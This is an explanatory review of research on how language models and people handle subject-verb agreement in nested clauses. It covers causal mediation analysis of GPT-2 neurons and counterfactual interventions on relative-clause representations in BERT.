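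### What Italian speakers did

Lakretz and colleagues then asked whether people have a similar limit. They tested 61 psychology students, all native speakers of Italian, on 540 sentences each over two days. The words appeared one at a time, two per second, and participants reported whether the sentence was acceptable. A third of the sentences had one verb with the wrong number, as in the Italian equivalent of "The brother that the student welcome loves the farmers". A missed violation counted as an error on that verb.

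If people relied on a similarly small store, a difference in number between the two subjects should cause more errors on the inner verb than on the outer one. It did, in both long nested sentences (p = 0.008) and short ones (p = 0.02). Distance alone cannot explain this, because the outer subject is always further from its verb.

The results did not confirm the other prediction, that people would have significantly more trouble with the inner verb when its dependency was long. People made somewhat more errors in the long sentences, but the increase caused by differing subjects was not significantly larger than in the short ones. On the inner verb of the long sentences, people stayed above chance, though only marginally (p = 0.028), while the network fell below chance.

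This last comparison is inexact because the network and the human participants did different tasks. The network chose between two verb forms, so an error means it preferred the wrong one. A participant who had lost track of the sentence could answer "correct" and miss the violation without preferring the wrong verb. A 50% error rate therefore doesn't mean quite the same thing for humans as it does for the network.

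The prediction's success could also have other explanations. Lakretz and colleagues discuss a theory of human memory in which each verb triggers a search for its subject, and similar nouns interfere with the search. Simulations based on this theory predict longer processing times at inner verbs than at outer ones, which would fit the students' errors. The experiment therefore shows that people and the network have trouble in the same place, but it doesn't show that they share a mechanism.

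Lakretz and colleagues suggest that the network and people may differ in degree. The network can manage only one long dependency at a time, while people can manage two but would fail on three. They leave this for later experiments to test.

### How much training might help

Lakretz and colleagues reject the explanation that the network failed simply because it had seen too few nested sentences. They note that its training text had about 80 million words, while a child hears fewer than 30 million in the first three years, and that long nested sentences are rare in ordinary language too. But the human participants were about 23 years old on average, with far more than three years of exposure to language, so the comparison doesn't rule out a role for the amount of text.

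Lakretz and colleagues trained recurrent networks on artificial sentences with up to five levels of nesting, and the networks still failed on sentences with deeper nesting. Training on more examples can therefore increase the depth that networks handle without producing a procedure that works at any depth.

*Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) reports that nested clauses in the training text led a language model to prefer rules based on sentence structure. Without such clauses, a model can often predict the verb from the few words before it, so training puts less pressure on it to learn a structural rule. Nested clauses make this shortcut less reliable because they put material of varying length between a subject and its verb.

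### Three extra words in transformers

The explanation based on number units applies to a network that must keep everything in one hidden state. A transformer can look back at the position of "father" when it reaches the inner verb, so a shortage of storage units should not cause the same failure. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) cites mathematical constructions in which self-attention, the operation that attention heads perform, recognises nested patterns such as matching brackets up to a chosen depth. These constructions show that a transformer can represent such patterns, but do not show that it learns to do so from ordinary text.

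*Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (2021) first reported the corresponding test on transformers, using four sizes of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The published version, *Can Transformers Process Recursive Nested Constructions, Like Humans?* (Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues, 2022), added RoBERTa, which sees the words on both sides of a gap, and two Italian transformers.

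In sentences such as "The keys that the man holds are", the GPT-2 models made almost no errors on the inner verb ("holds"). The three smaller models made more errors on the outer verb ("are"), but their error rates were at most 20% even when the two subjects differed in number. The largest model was nearly perfect on both verbs.

The researchers then added a three-word phrase between the inner subject and its verb, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are". All four GPT-2 models fell below chance on the inner verb in one case, when the outer subject was plural, the inner subject singular and the attractor plural, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinets". They stayed above chance on the outer verb, even though it was farther from its subject. Distance alone therefore does not explain the failure, as was also true of the recurrent network.

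A fixed preference for plural verbs cannot fully explain GPT-2's errors, although GPT-2 failed only in a combination that needs a singular verb, and the models made more errors on singular subjects in general. Such a preference would also have caused failures when all three nouns were singular, but the models did not fall below chance there, so the plural nouns in the sentence must contribute to the error. The evidence against a fixed preference is stronger for RoBERTa, which fell below chance both in this combination and in the reverse one, where a plural inner subject stands between two singular nouns.

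The Italian transformers already scored below chance on the outer verb in the short nested sentences when the two subjects differed in number. Lakretz and colleagues suspected that the models had too little training and drew no further conclusions from them.

The recurrent network and GPT-2 fail on the same verb, but possibly for different reasons. Researchers found the recurrent network's number units first and predicted the failure from them, whereas for GPT-2 they had only accuracy scores. GPT-2's attention heads might copy the number of "keys" or "cabinets" instead of "man", or copy all three and combine them badly. The scores are consistent with any of these explanations.

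### Lampinen's reply

Andrew Lampinen, a researcher at DeepMind, objected that the comparison with people was unfair. As Millière and Rathkopf (2024) summarise his argument in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, the human participants received instructions, training and feedback, while the models received only the beginning of a sentence. The Italian experiment supports his description. Each of its two sessions started with 40 practice sentences, and participants learned after every sentence whether they had answered correctly.

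Lampinen put a few example sentences before each test sentence, because a single unfinished sentence doesn't indicate that the task is to follow the grammar of nested clauses. The examples give the model information about the task without changing its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. He tested two versions of DeepMind's Chinchilla, with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters.

Lappin (2026) reports in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* that the smaller model, when given two examples, did at least as well as people and surpassed them on some of the more complex sentences. The larger model outperformed people on almost all the nested structures. Both models improved significantly with eight examples. According to Lampinen, even the two examples gave the models less information than the instructions gave people. Millière and Rathkopf add that the models also did well on sentences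 with deeper nesting than anyone had tested on people.

These results undermine the claim that transformers in general cannot handle nested agreement. They do not show that GPT-2 could have handled it with the same help, because even the smaller Chinchilla has more than four times as many parameters as the largest GPT-2. But size alone does not seem to explain the results. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey that cites Lampinen's work, notes that large models also lose accuracy as the subject gets further from the verb, and that two examples reduce this loss significantly.

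Two examples are very unlikely to teach a model English agreement from nothing, so they probably make it rely more on something it had already learned. Millière and Rathkopf take the case as a warning against confusing performance (how well a system does on a particular test) with competence (what it can do under ideal conditions).

*Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) argues that this distinction does not apply to current language models as it does to people. People's trouble with nested clauses can be explained by limited time and working memory, but it argues that there is no reason to think more of either would change a model's behaviour on such sentences or on agreement. Lampinen's experiment does not test that claim directly, since he changed the context, not the time or memory available. But it does show that a model's score on unprompted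 sentences can underestimate its ability.

The effect of the examples is hard to interpret as evidence for either one rule or many cues. If a single internal state always determined agreement from the structural subject, examples should make little difference. If the model combines several signals, the examples might increase the weight of the right one. But they might instead help the model identify the inner subject, after which a single state could control the verb. An experimenter would have to compare the model's internal states with and without the examples to find out which happens.

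### Newer models

The evidence on nested agreement still comes mainly from older models. Lappin's June 2026 review bases its discussion of transformers on GPT-2, RoBERTa and Chinchilla. Tests of newer models on nested clauses have examined comprehension rather than agreement.

*Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) uses sentences with two nested clauses, such as "The sculptor that the model that the photographer interviewed inspired rested". Their past-tense verbs have the same form for singular and plural subjects, so these sentences cannot show whether the agreement error has disappeared.

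*The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tests six models with 9,720 comprehension questions about 360 sentences with one to six levels of nesting. Each plausible sentence has an implausible counterpart with the same structure. As nesting deepened, accuracy fell and the advantage of plausible sentences over implausible ones grew, reaching a median of more than 25 percentage points. The models thus relied more on what usually happens in the world when the structure was harder to follow.

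Neither test shows whether models from 2025 and 2026 would still choose "hold" after "The keys that the man near the cabinets". *Understanding LLM Failures* describes a suitable test, which compares the probabilities of "was" and "were" after a nested beginning while varying the depth of nesting and whether each noun is singular or plural. Running it on the same models with and without examples in the prompt would also show how much of any improvement comes from the prompt rather than the models.

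## Causal mediation analysis of neurons in GPT-2, Transformer-XL and XLNet

GPT-2's errors on nested clauses show which sentences are hard for the model, but not how it chooses a verb form. Finlayson and colleagues looked for the neurons that affect this choice in GPT-2, Transformer-XL and XLNet. They set one neuron at a time to the value it takes when the subject has the opposite number, and measured how far this shifted the model's prediction towards the other verb form.

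Statisticians call this approach causal mediation analysis. In a standard example, a drug affects patients' health both directly and by causing headaches, for which they take aspirin. The aspirin, which also affects their health, is the mediator. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, used the approach to study gender bias in language models. They replaced "nurse" with "man" in "The nurse said that", compared the probabilities of "he" and "she", and treated each neuron as a possible mediator. Finlayson and colleagues replaced a singular subject with its plural, or the reverse, and compared the probabilities of the singular and plural forms of a verb.

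### Total and indirect effects

Both measures start from a ratio with the wrong verb form on top:

y = P(wrong form) / P(right form)

A ratio below 1 means the model prefers the right form. For example, if y were 0.02 after "The key to the cabinets" and 0.05 after "The keys to the cabinets", the model would prefer "is" by 50 to 1 in the singular prompt and "are" by 20 to 1 in the plural one.

Now replace "key" with "keys" in the singular prompt, but keep dividing P(are) by P(is). The ratio rises from 0.02 to 1/0.05 = 20, which is a thousandfold increase. The total effect is the relative change:

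total effect = (ratio after the swap / ratio before it) − 1 = 1 / (0.02 × 0.05) − 1 = 999

Starting from the plural prompt gives the same result, because the ratio then rises from 0.05 to 50.

The total effect measures how strongly the subject's number changes the model's preference between verb forms, not whether the model gets both verbs right. A model with a ratio of 2 on the singular prompt would choose the wrong verb there, but if its ratio on the plural prompt were 0.001, the total effect would still be 499. A few extreme prompts can also dominate the average total effect. For example, nine prompts with a total effect of 99 and one with 9,999 have an average of 1,089.

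The natural indirect effect measures the same relative change after patching a single neuron. If giving a neuron its value from "The keys to the cabinets" raises the ratio for the singular prompt from 0.02 to 0.03, its indirect effect is 0.03/0.02 − 1 = 0.5. A negative effect means that the neuron shifts the model away from the verb form that the subject requires. The effect is called "natural" because the replacement value is one that the neuron takes on another input, rather than an arbitrary value such as zero.

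Indirect effects do not add up to the total effect, because changes in a ratio multiply. If 17 neurons each raised the ratio by 50% and acted independently, together they would raise it about a thousandfold, although their indirect effects add up to only 8.5. A neuron with a small indirect effect can therefore matter as part of a group.

"Neuron" here means one of the numbers in a word's vector, not a neuron inside an MLP. GPT-2 Medium has 1,024 neurons per word in each of its 24 layers, and another 1,024 in layer 0, which holds the word's vector before any processing.

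### Six sentence structures and seven models

Finlayson and colleagues extended the templates that Lakretz and colleagues had written for the recurrent network, adding more words and relative clauses. They drew 300 random prompts for each of six structures.

| Structure | Example | What separates subject and verb |
|---|---|---|
| Simple agreement | The athlete confuses | nothing |
| Within an object relative clause | The friend that the lawyers like | nothing |
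| Across one adverb | The kids gently admire | one word |
| Across two adverbs | The father openly and deliberately avoids | three words |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The mother behind the cars approves | a phrase with a noun |
| Across an object relative clause | The farmer that the parents love confuses | a clause with a noun and a verb |

The subject of the tested verb is the first noun in every structure except the second. In the last two structures, the intervening noun was either singular or plural. Including or omitting "that" in the relative clauses made little difference to the indirect effects.

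The five versions of GPT-2 ranged from DistilGPT-2, with 6 layers and 768 neurons per layer, to GPT-2 XL, with 48 layers and 1,600 neurons per layer. Transformer-XL, like GPT-2, predicts text from left to right, but can use much more of the preceding text. XLNet learned to predict words in many shuffled orders, but it processed the test prompts from left to right.

As a control, Finlayson and colleagues repeated the measurements on GPT-2 models with random weights. The total effects were always close to zero, so the trained models' preferences come from training and not from the architecture alone.

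### How strongly GPT-2 prefers the right verb

When the verb directly followed its subject, the average total effects in GPT-2 were between 1,000 and 5,000 across model sizes. Vig and colleagues had found total effects below 250 for gender bias. Larger models did not have consistently larger effects, although other studies had found that they choose the right verb more often. A model can become more accurate by correcting a few errors it made by a small margin, without widening its margin on sentences it already gets right.

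Adverbs between the subject and the verb increased the total effect, most of all in the two smallest models. Finlayson and colleagues suspect that an adverb signals that a verb will soon follow. They found that the correct verb form gained more probability than the incorrect one; equal gains would not have changed the ratio between them. A prepositional phrase or relative clause reduced the total effect. Distance alone does not explain the reduction, because a phrase with one intervening noun can put as many words between subject and verb as two adverbs do.

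Because the total effect multiplies the results for singular and plural subjects, it hides any difference between them. Finlayson and colleagues therefore also reported 1/y separately for singular and plural subjects, which in the invented example would be 50 and 20. In GPT-2 Medium, plural subjects had the larger margin in every structure, whether the other noun was singular or plural. They suggest that the plural may be GPT-2's default, a question that later work on sparse features takes up. They compare it with the default that Jumelet and colleagues found in the recurrent network, but that network's overall default was singular.

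GPT-2's margin also depended on whether other nouns in the sentence were singular or plural. With the subject's number held constant, the margin was larger when an intervening noun had the same number as the subject. The influence was clearest inside relative clauses, where the other noun comes before the subject. A plural outer noun, as in "The friends that the lawyer likes", greatly reduced the margin for a singular inner subject and greatly increased it for a plural one. Lakretz and colleagues found that GPT-2 rarely chooses the wrong inner verb in such short nested sentences, so measuring accuracy alone would largely miss this influence. If a single state carried only the subject's number and determined the verb form by itself, the outer noun should have no such effect.

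### Two profiles across the layers

To find where in the models agreement happens, Finlayson and colleagues took the 5% of neurons with the highest indirect effects in each layer and plotted their average effect by layer. GPT-2 showed two distinct patterns across layers.

In GPT-2, the effects rose towards the last layers when the verb directly followed the subject, both in simple agreement and within relative clauses. When anything came between them, even a single adverb, the effects peaked at layer 0 and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell sharply to zero at the top. Transformer-XL had the same two profiles. In XLNet, all structures had similar profiles, and the effects approached zero in the last layer even when the verb directly followed the subject.

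Finlayson and colleagues base their claim that GPT-2 and Transformer-XL have two mechanisms on these profiles. They compare the two mechanisms to the short-range and long-range number units in the recurrent network. They infer a single mechanism for XLNet, and suggest that training on shuffled word orders kept the model from developing separate solutions for near and distant subjects.

The profiles looked much the same in all sizes of GPT-2, but in larger models the peak effects were lower and spread over more layers. Finlayson and colleagues conclude that larger models distribute agreement over more neurons.

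### One mechanism could produce both profiles

A profile shows in which layers changing a neuron affects the verb, but not what the neurons compute. In this experiment, the profile's shape also depends on the word at which the researchers change the neurons.

Vig and colleagues changed neurons only at the position of the swapped word. Finlayson and colleagues adopted their approach without stating the position, but their results suggest that they also changed neurons only at the subject. At layer 0, the vectors for "The key to the cabinets" and "The keys to the cabinets" differ only at the subject, so the peak at that layer must come from the subject's position. The model predicts the next word from the last layer's vector for "cabinets", so changing neurons at "cabinets" should have produced clear effects in that layer, but there were none.

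If the changes were at the subject, the drop to zero follows from how a transformer works. Information about "key" can reach the position of "cabinets", where the model predicts the verb, only through attention heads. There are no more heads after the last layer, so a change in that layer at "key" cannot affect the verb, whatever mechanism the model uses. In the prompt "The key", the subject is the last word and the model predicts the verb from the vector at that position, so a change in the last layer can affect the verb directly.

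This would explain why one adverb has the same effect on the profile as an entire clause, since either one moves the prediction away from the subject's position. The model might still use a single mechanism that moves the subject's number only when necessary. If so, by the time the decline begins after the upper-middle layers, attention heads have already copied the number elsewhere. Later studies found heads that do such copying. Yao and colleagues found them in Pythia-1b, and *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (2024) found one in another transformer that writes the subject's number along a single direction.

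The layer-0 peak isn't evidence of a special agreement mechanism either. Changing all 1,024 numbers of the subject's vector at layer 0 would amount to replacing the word "key" with "keys", so some of those numbers must affect the verb in any model whose choice of verb depends on the subject.

XLNet's single profile also fits this explanation. XLNet predicts a word from a separate vector for the missing position, so the subject is never at the position of the prediction, even in "The athlete confuses". Information about the subject's number must always move to that position, and changing the subject's vector after the last layer cannot affect the prediction. This arrangement could produce the similar profiles even if shuffled training does not affect the number of mechanisms.

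But the subject's position may not explain every difference. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (Mueller, Xia and Linzen, 2022) extended the experiment to models of several languages and to BERT, a transformer that fills a gap in a sentence using the words on both sides. BERT also makes its prediction at the gap, so the subject's number has to move there whether or not the subject is adjacent, yet its profiles still differed between adjacent and separated subjects. Something else must therefore distinguish the two cases in BERT, though it could be a difference in timing within one mechanism.

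Mueller and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the original study, no longer inferred two mechanisms from two profiles. They wrote that a model might have two separate mechanisms, or might encode agreement in one way but use the information differently depending on the sentence's structure, and that they could not tell from their results which was true.

In the control with untrained, random-weight models, the effects peaked at layer 0 and then stayed near zero in all structures. Finlayson and colleagues conclude that training, not the architecture, produces nearly all of the effects. This is right about the size of the effects, but an untrained model has no number information to send from the subject to the verb. The control therefore cannot show whether the architecture shapes how the effects vary across layers once a model has learned to send that information.

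A more direct comparison would change the neurons at the last word before the verb in every structure. If the same late neurons controlled the verb after "The key" and after "The key to the cabinets", the two structures would share at least the final stage of agreement. Finding that different neurons controlled it would be better evidence for two mechanisms than the existing profiles are.

### Which neurons the structures share

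Two structures can have the same profile and still depend on different neurons in each layer. Finlayson and colleagues therefore also checked which neurons were in the top 5% of each layer, which is about 51 neurons in GPT-2 Medium. Two random groups of that size from the same layer would share between two and three neurons on average.

They compared the overlap with a measure of how similar the structures are grammatically. Seven features determined this measure:

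- whether anything separates the subject and verb, and how many words do
- whether there is an adverb, a prepositional phrase or a relative clause
- whether there is another noun, and whether it is singular or plural

Two sentences that differ only in the number of the intervening noun are very similar on this scale, while simple agreement and agreement across a relative clause are far apart. In layer 21 of GPT-2 Medium, structures with more features in common also tended to share more neurons, although nobody had given the model any explicit information about grammar.

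The match is suggestive but not a strict test. Finlayson and colleagues chose the features themselves and did not ask people to judge the sentences. They also gave the number of intervening words more weight after their first version made agreement within a relative clause look too similar to agreement across one, and they displayed each model's best-fitting layer. In DistilGPT-2, for which they give results for every layer, the distance from the predicted pattern was 510 in the best layer, 565 in the next best and 1,301 in the last. The overlap in the last layer was almost zero. This is unsurprising for separated subjects, since no neuron in that layer has any effect and a ranking would reflect little more than noise.

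In Transformer-XL, structures shared more neurons overall, and whether the intervening noun was singular or plural mattered more than the kind of phrase it was in. This fits poorly with a mechanism that uses only the subject noun. Contrary to the prediction, simple agreement also shared more neurons with the structures that have an intervening noun than with agreement inside a relative clause. Neurons that track the first noun could produce this pattern, because swapping the subject changes the first noun in simple agreement and in agreement across a phrase, but changes the second noun in agreement inside a relative clause.

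XLNet's similar profiles suggest a single mechanism, which should lead to a large overlap in neurons between all structures. However, the overlap was lower than in the other models and only slightly higher between structures with an intervening noun. Finlayson and colleagues acknowledge that this looks more like specialised neurons for particular structures. The two results are compatible if the profiles mainly reflect the path from the subject to the prediction, because different neurons can carry the subject's number along similar paths. In that case, XLNet's single profile is little evidence that it has one agreement mechanism.

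Even a large overlap would not show what the shared neurons respond to. Mueller and colleagues tested whether they simply respond to frequent word pairs. They swapped words in pairs such as "coaxial cable" and "police officer" and looked for the neurons that affected the second word. In the two multilingual models where they compared these neurons with the top neurons for agreement, almost none were in both groups. Frequent word pairs are therefore an unlikely explanation, but the comparison does not show whether the neurons respond to the number of the subject or of the first noun.

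### The search for attention heads

Finlayson and colleagues also looked for attention heads that affect agreement among the 144 in GPT-2 Small. Swapping the subject's number gave no consistent result. Positive and negative effects were about equally common in most structures, and their sum was near zero. The researchers say the effects may be noise.

This is probably because the intervention changed the heads' attention weights and not the content they copy. Vig and colleagues' version of the method works this way, and Finlayson and colleagues appear to have used it too, since they link their result to earlier work that found no clear connection between attention weights and syntactic behaviour.

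If a head always puts 90% of its attention on the subject, whether that is "key" or "keys", swapping its attention weights between the two prompts changes nothing. But the content it copies is singular in one case and plural in the other, so the head could carry all the information about number and still have an indirect effect of zero in this test. Yao and colleagues found the head that moves number information in Pythia-1b by replacing a head's full output instead.

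Finlayson and colleagues then set attention heads to zero and found more consistent effects. One head in the bottom layer had an effect in every sentence structure. It always attended to the second word of the prompt, and another head two layers higher always attended to the fifth. They infer that attention in the lower layers may depend largely on the position of important words rather than on sentence structure.

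The templates make this hard to interpret. The first noun is the second word of every prompt, as in "The athlete" or "The mother behind the cars". A head that always attends to the second word will therefore attend to the right subject in every structure except agreement within a relative clause. Such a head could follow the first-noun shortcut, but it would fail on natural sentences that begin differently. A large effect from setting a head to zero also does not prove that the head carries information about grammatical number. Several heads in the top layers had smaller positive effects that together sometimes came close to those in the lower layers, except when only adverbs separated the subject and verb. Structural information may be spread over these heads.

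### What changing one neuron at a time can miss

Aaron Mueller, a co-author of the GPT-2 study, later pointed out in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) that such experiments, which change one component at a time, can miss causes that are each sufficient by themselves.

Suppose two neurons both carry the subject's number, and a model predicts "are" whenever at least one of them signals a plural. After "The keys", both do. Switching either one to its singular value doesn't change the verb, because the other still produces "are", so each has an indirect effect of zero even though together they fully control the verb. After "The key", switching either neuron to its plural value changes the verb to "are". A neuron's indirect effect can therefore depend on the direction of the switch.

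Redundancy may also affect the comparison between model sizes. If individual neurons have smaller effects in a larger model, each may contribute less, or more of them may perform the same function. The measurements do not distinguish between these cases.

Mueller and colleagues partly solved the problem by changing neurons in increasingly large groups, starting with those that had the largest individual effects. For simple agreement in GPT-2, they had to change 17.5% of all neurons to match the total effect. The combined effect was greatest at 25%, and changing more neurons reduced it because many of the additional ones weakly favoured the wrong verb form.

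These group experiments also cast doubt on one of the original conclusions. Finlayson and colleagues had found lower individual effects when words separated the subject from its verb, and suggested that fewer neurons might carry the information in those cases. Mueller and colleagues found the opposite in XGLM, a multilingual model related in design to GPT-2. When a relative clause separated the subject from its verb, almost every additional group of neurons increased the effect, so the information seemed to be spread over most of the model. In simple agreement, the effect reached its maximum with a smaller share of neurons. Low individual effects may therefore mean that many neurons carry the information.

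The method misses neurons that respond only to a noun between the subject and the verb, even when it changes larger groups of neurons. The two prompts differ only in the subject, so an intervening noun such as "cars" is the same in both. A neuron that responds only to whether "cars" is singular or plural keeps the same value after the swap and has an indirect effect of zero, however strongly it pushes the model towards the wrong verb. The short-range units in the recurrent network, which switch to the number of the last noun, would have almost no indirect effect in this experiment whenever another noun intervened.

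The method therefore finds neurons that pass on the number of the swapped noun, but it cannot show how the model selects that noun over the others. Testing that requires intervening on the model's information about the sentence's structure without changing any nouns.

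## Changing relative-clause information inside BERT

In "The skater the officers love ___ happy", the missing verb should be "is". It lies outside the relative clause "the officers love", so its subject is "skater". If the gap were part of the clause, "officers" would be the more likely subject and "are" the more likely verb, so choosing the right verb depends on knowing where the clause ends.

Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, tested whether BERT uses relative-clause information for agreement. They kept the words the same and changed only the part of BERT's internal state that distinguishes words inside a relative clause from words outside it. If BERT uses the clause boundary to find the subject, changing this state to mark the gap as inside the clause should make "are" more likely. BERT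 also processes the words after the gap, but "happy" fits either verb.

### Finding the directions that encode the clause

To change this information, the researchers first had to find it. They used iterative nullspace projection, a method that Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, had developed to remove information such as gender from word vectors. It works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to tell words inside a relative clause from words outside one. The classifier multiplies each number in a word's vector by a weight and adds up the results. A positive sum means "inside" and a negative sum means "outside". The weights define a direction w in the model's state space.
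2. Remove that direction from every vector h. If w has length 1, the new vector is h − (w · h)w, where w · h is the classifier's sum. The sum is now zero for every word, so this classifier can no longer tell the two groups apart.
3. Train another classifier on the remaining vectors. It has to find a new direction, at right angles to the first. Remove that one too, and repeat.

One round is rarely enough, because several directions can each carry part of the same information. Together, these directions span a subspace that a classifier can use to predict the property. The nullspace contains every vector at right angles to that subspace.

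The method finds only information that a linear classifier can read. When Ravfogel, Elazar and their co-workers used it to remove gender from word vectors in 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still recovered gender 85% of the time.

### Moving a word into or out of the clause

Erasing the boundary information would leave the gap neither inside nor outside the clause, which never happens in a real sentence. AlterRep, the method that Ravfogel, Prasad and their co-workers introduced, sets the information to a chosen value instead. It splits the vector into its nullspace part and its components along the directions w₁, w₂ and so on, and changes only the components:

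inside version = nullspace part + α × Σ |wᵢ · h| wᵢ

outside version = nullspace part − α × Σ |wᵢ · h| wᵢ

The number α sets the strength of the change. Because the absolute value is never negative, every classifier classifies the first version as inside the clause and the second as outside it, whatever the original vector was.

For example, suppose a state has only two numbers, (3, −1), and the second one encodes whether the word is inside a relative clause. The direction w is then (0, 1) and the classifier's sum is −1, meaning "outside". The nullspace part is (3, 0). With a strength of 4, the results are:

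| Version | State | Classifier's sum |
|---|---|---|
| Original | (3, −1) | −1 |
| Information erased | (3, 0) | 0 |
| Inside | (3, 4) | 4 |
| Outside | (3, −4) | −4 |

The 3 stays the same, along with anything it encodes, such as whether the subject is singular or plural. With a strength of 1, the inside version would be (3, 1), a mirror image of the original. A higher strength exaggerates the relative-clause information. The researchers used 4 in their main experiments.

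### The sentences

The classifiers' training data contained 4,800 sentences for each of five types of relative clause. The last column of the table matters for interpreting the results.

| Type | Example | Role of the noun inside the clause |
|---|---|---|
| Object, with "that" | The conspiracy that the employee welcomed | subject |
| Object, without "that" | The conspiracy the employee welcomed | subject |
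| Passive, with "that was" | The conspiracy that was welcomed by the employee | not the subject |
| Passive, reduced | The conspiracy welcomed by the employee | not the subject |
| Active subject | The employee that welcomed the conspiracy | object |

A classifier could take a shortcut here too, such as learning which words tend to occur in relative clauses. To prevent this, the researchers added sentences with nearly the same words in nearly the same order but no relative clause. For example, "book" is inside a relative clause in "My cousin that liked the book hated movies" but not in "My cousin liked the book and hated movies".

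All the verbs were in the past tense, so the classifiers could not use a singular or plural verb form to detect the relative clause. Otherwise, the intervention might have changed the verb's number directly instead of changing which noun it agrees with.

BERT-base, the main model, has 12 layers, each of which represents a word as a vector of 768 numbers. The researchers found eight directions for each clause type in each layer. They changed the vector at the gap in one layer at a time and let the later layers run as usual.

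For the agreement test they used Marvin and Linzen's sentences with relative clauses, and added passive clauses to cover all five types. There were 1,750 sentences per construction, and the missing verb was always "is" or "are". The score was the probability of error:

P(error) = P(wrong verb) / [P(wrong verb) + P(right verb)]

If "is" is right and has a probability of 0.18, while "are" has 0.02, the probability of error is 10%.

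### Three predictions and what happened

Ravfogel, Prasad and their co-workers derived three predictions for a model that uses clause boundaries as English grammar requires:

- With an attractor inside the clause, the inside version should raise the probability of error and the outside version should lower it.
- Neither version should matter when both nouns have the same number, or when there is no relative clause.
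- If BERT has one general category of relative clause, directions learned from one type should also work on the others.

The first prediction held only in the middle layers of BERT-base. The inside version raised the probability of error in layers 5 to 8, with the largest increase, 14 percentage points, in layer 7. The outside version lowered it by at most 2 percentage points (in layer 6), and the error bars before and after the change overlapped.

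The outside version could not lower the average probability of error by much, because it was already only 8%. On sentences where BERT originally preferred the wrong verb, the outside version lowered the probability of error by up to 16 points and made BERT prefer the right verb in up to 30% of cases. The increase in the probability of error from the inside version is stronger evidence, because it does not depend on selecting sentences by their outcome. Accuracy on sentences that BERT got wrong starts at zero, so it can only rise.

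The second prediction also held. The probability of error did not change significantly in sentences such as "The officers that love the skaters ___ nice", where both nouns are plural, or "The officer ___ nice", which has no relative clause. The intervention therefore did not simply damage BERT's ability to make verbs agree. It also had no significant effect on "The bankers knew the officer ___ nice", where the blank is in an embedded clause that is not a relative clause, so the directions seem specific to relative clauses.

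As a further control, the researchers repeated the procedure with ten random subspaces of the same size. These sometimes changed the probability of error very slightly, but not in the predicted pattern. The main results were similar with other numbers of directions and other strengths. At a strength of 8, however, errors rose somewhat even in sentences that the intervention should not affect, perhaps because such extreme states don't resemble any that BERT normally produces.

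### How far the change follows the rule

Together, these results show that BERT uses information about relative clauses to determine which noun the verb agrees with, something the experiments on number units and neurons could not show.

But the effect is limited. An increase of 14 points brings the average probability of error to about 22%, so BERT still gave most of the probability to the right verb, even when all eight classifiers put the gap inside the clause. The intervention changed only one position in one layer, and BERT may have recovered the boundary from the other words. It may also rely on other cues, such as the first-noun shortcut, which would favour the right verb regardless of the boundary information because the subject is the first noun in every test sentence with a relative clause.

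The first prediction also has a problem. It fits object relatives, where the noun inside the clause is the clause's subject, but in "The officers that love the skater", "skater" is the object of "love". A second verb inside that clause would still agree with "officers", as in "the officers that love the skater and admire her". Moving the gap inside the clause should not by itself make a singular verb correct, unless BERT treats "skater" as the subject of another clause, as in "the officers that know the skater is nice". The passive types have the same problem.

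The 14 points are an average over all five types. If errors also rose in the subject and passive types, BERT may be using a simpler rule, such as "agree with a noun on the same side of the clause boundary". This rule depends on sentence structure, but it is still a cue rather than the full grammatical rule.

### One category of relative clause or several

The third prediction held in part. Directions learned from one type of relative clause also changed agreement in sentences with other types, in the same way but less strongly. There should have been no transfer if BERT encoded each type separately, and equally strong effects on every type if it encoded only one general category. Ravfogel, Prasad and their co-workers conclude that BERT has a partly shared representation of clause boundaries alongside information specific to each type.

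The part shared across relative-clause types is hard to explain by individual words. An object relative without "that" and a passive relative with "by" have few function words in common, and a classifier that relied on "by" would not help with the object relative. The type-specific part is less certain. A classifier trained only on passives may rely on "by" because it helps classification, even if BERT doesn't use it to choose the verb. Transfer would then be weaker because the directions were imprecise, not because BERT treats the types differently.

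Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, looked in Pythia models for a category broader than relative clauses. Relative clauses are one of several constructions in which a phrase appears away from its usual position, as in "I know who the man liked" or "It was the boy that the man liked". The researchers trained an intervention to make the model expect a phrase to be missing from its usual position in one construction, then applied it to others. The effect often transferred, but noticeably less for embedded questions and restrictive relative clauses (those that specify which person or thing the noun refers to).

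Subject-verb agreement served as a control, with pairs such as "The boy that the man liked is" and "The boys that the man liked are". The interventions affected the choice between "is" and "are" much less than they affected the related constructions. Pythia therefore seems to store the information that a phrase is missing largely separately from the number of the subject. This is consistent with clause structure helping the model select a noun, which then determines the verb's number, but the experiment did not test that link.

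### Why only the middle layers respond

In every layer of BERT-base after the initial word vectors, probes detected with over 90% accuracy whether a word was inside a relative clause, for all five types of clause. But changing this information affected agreement as predicted only in layers 5 to 8.

Most other sizes of BERT gave similar results. In BERT-large, the responsive layers were 12 to 17 of 24. Three smaller models, with four or eight layers, also had at least one layer near the middle where the inside version raised errors more than random changes did, but the outside version did not lower them correspondingly. The smallest model, with two layers, had no such layer.

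One possible explanation is that BERT selects the noun in the middle layers. If an intervention changes the boundary information earlier, later layers can work it out again from the surrounding words. If an intervention changes it later, BERT may already have copied the chosen noun's number to the gap, so the boundary information would still be readable but no longer needed.

However, the intervention itself may also work better in some layers than in others. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, checked several such methods on subject-verb agreement in BERT, using separate probes to see what each intervention had changed. A good intervention gives the target property its new value (completeness) and leaves other properties alone (selectivity). They combined the two scores, each between 0 and 1, into a measure of reliability:

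reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

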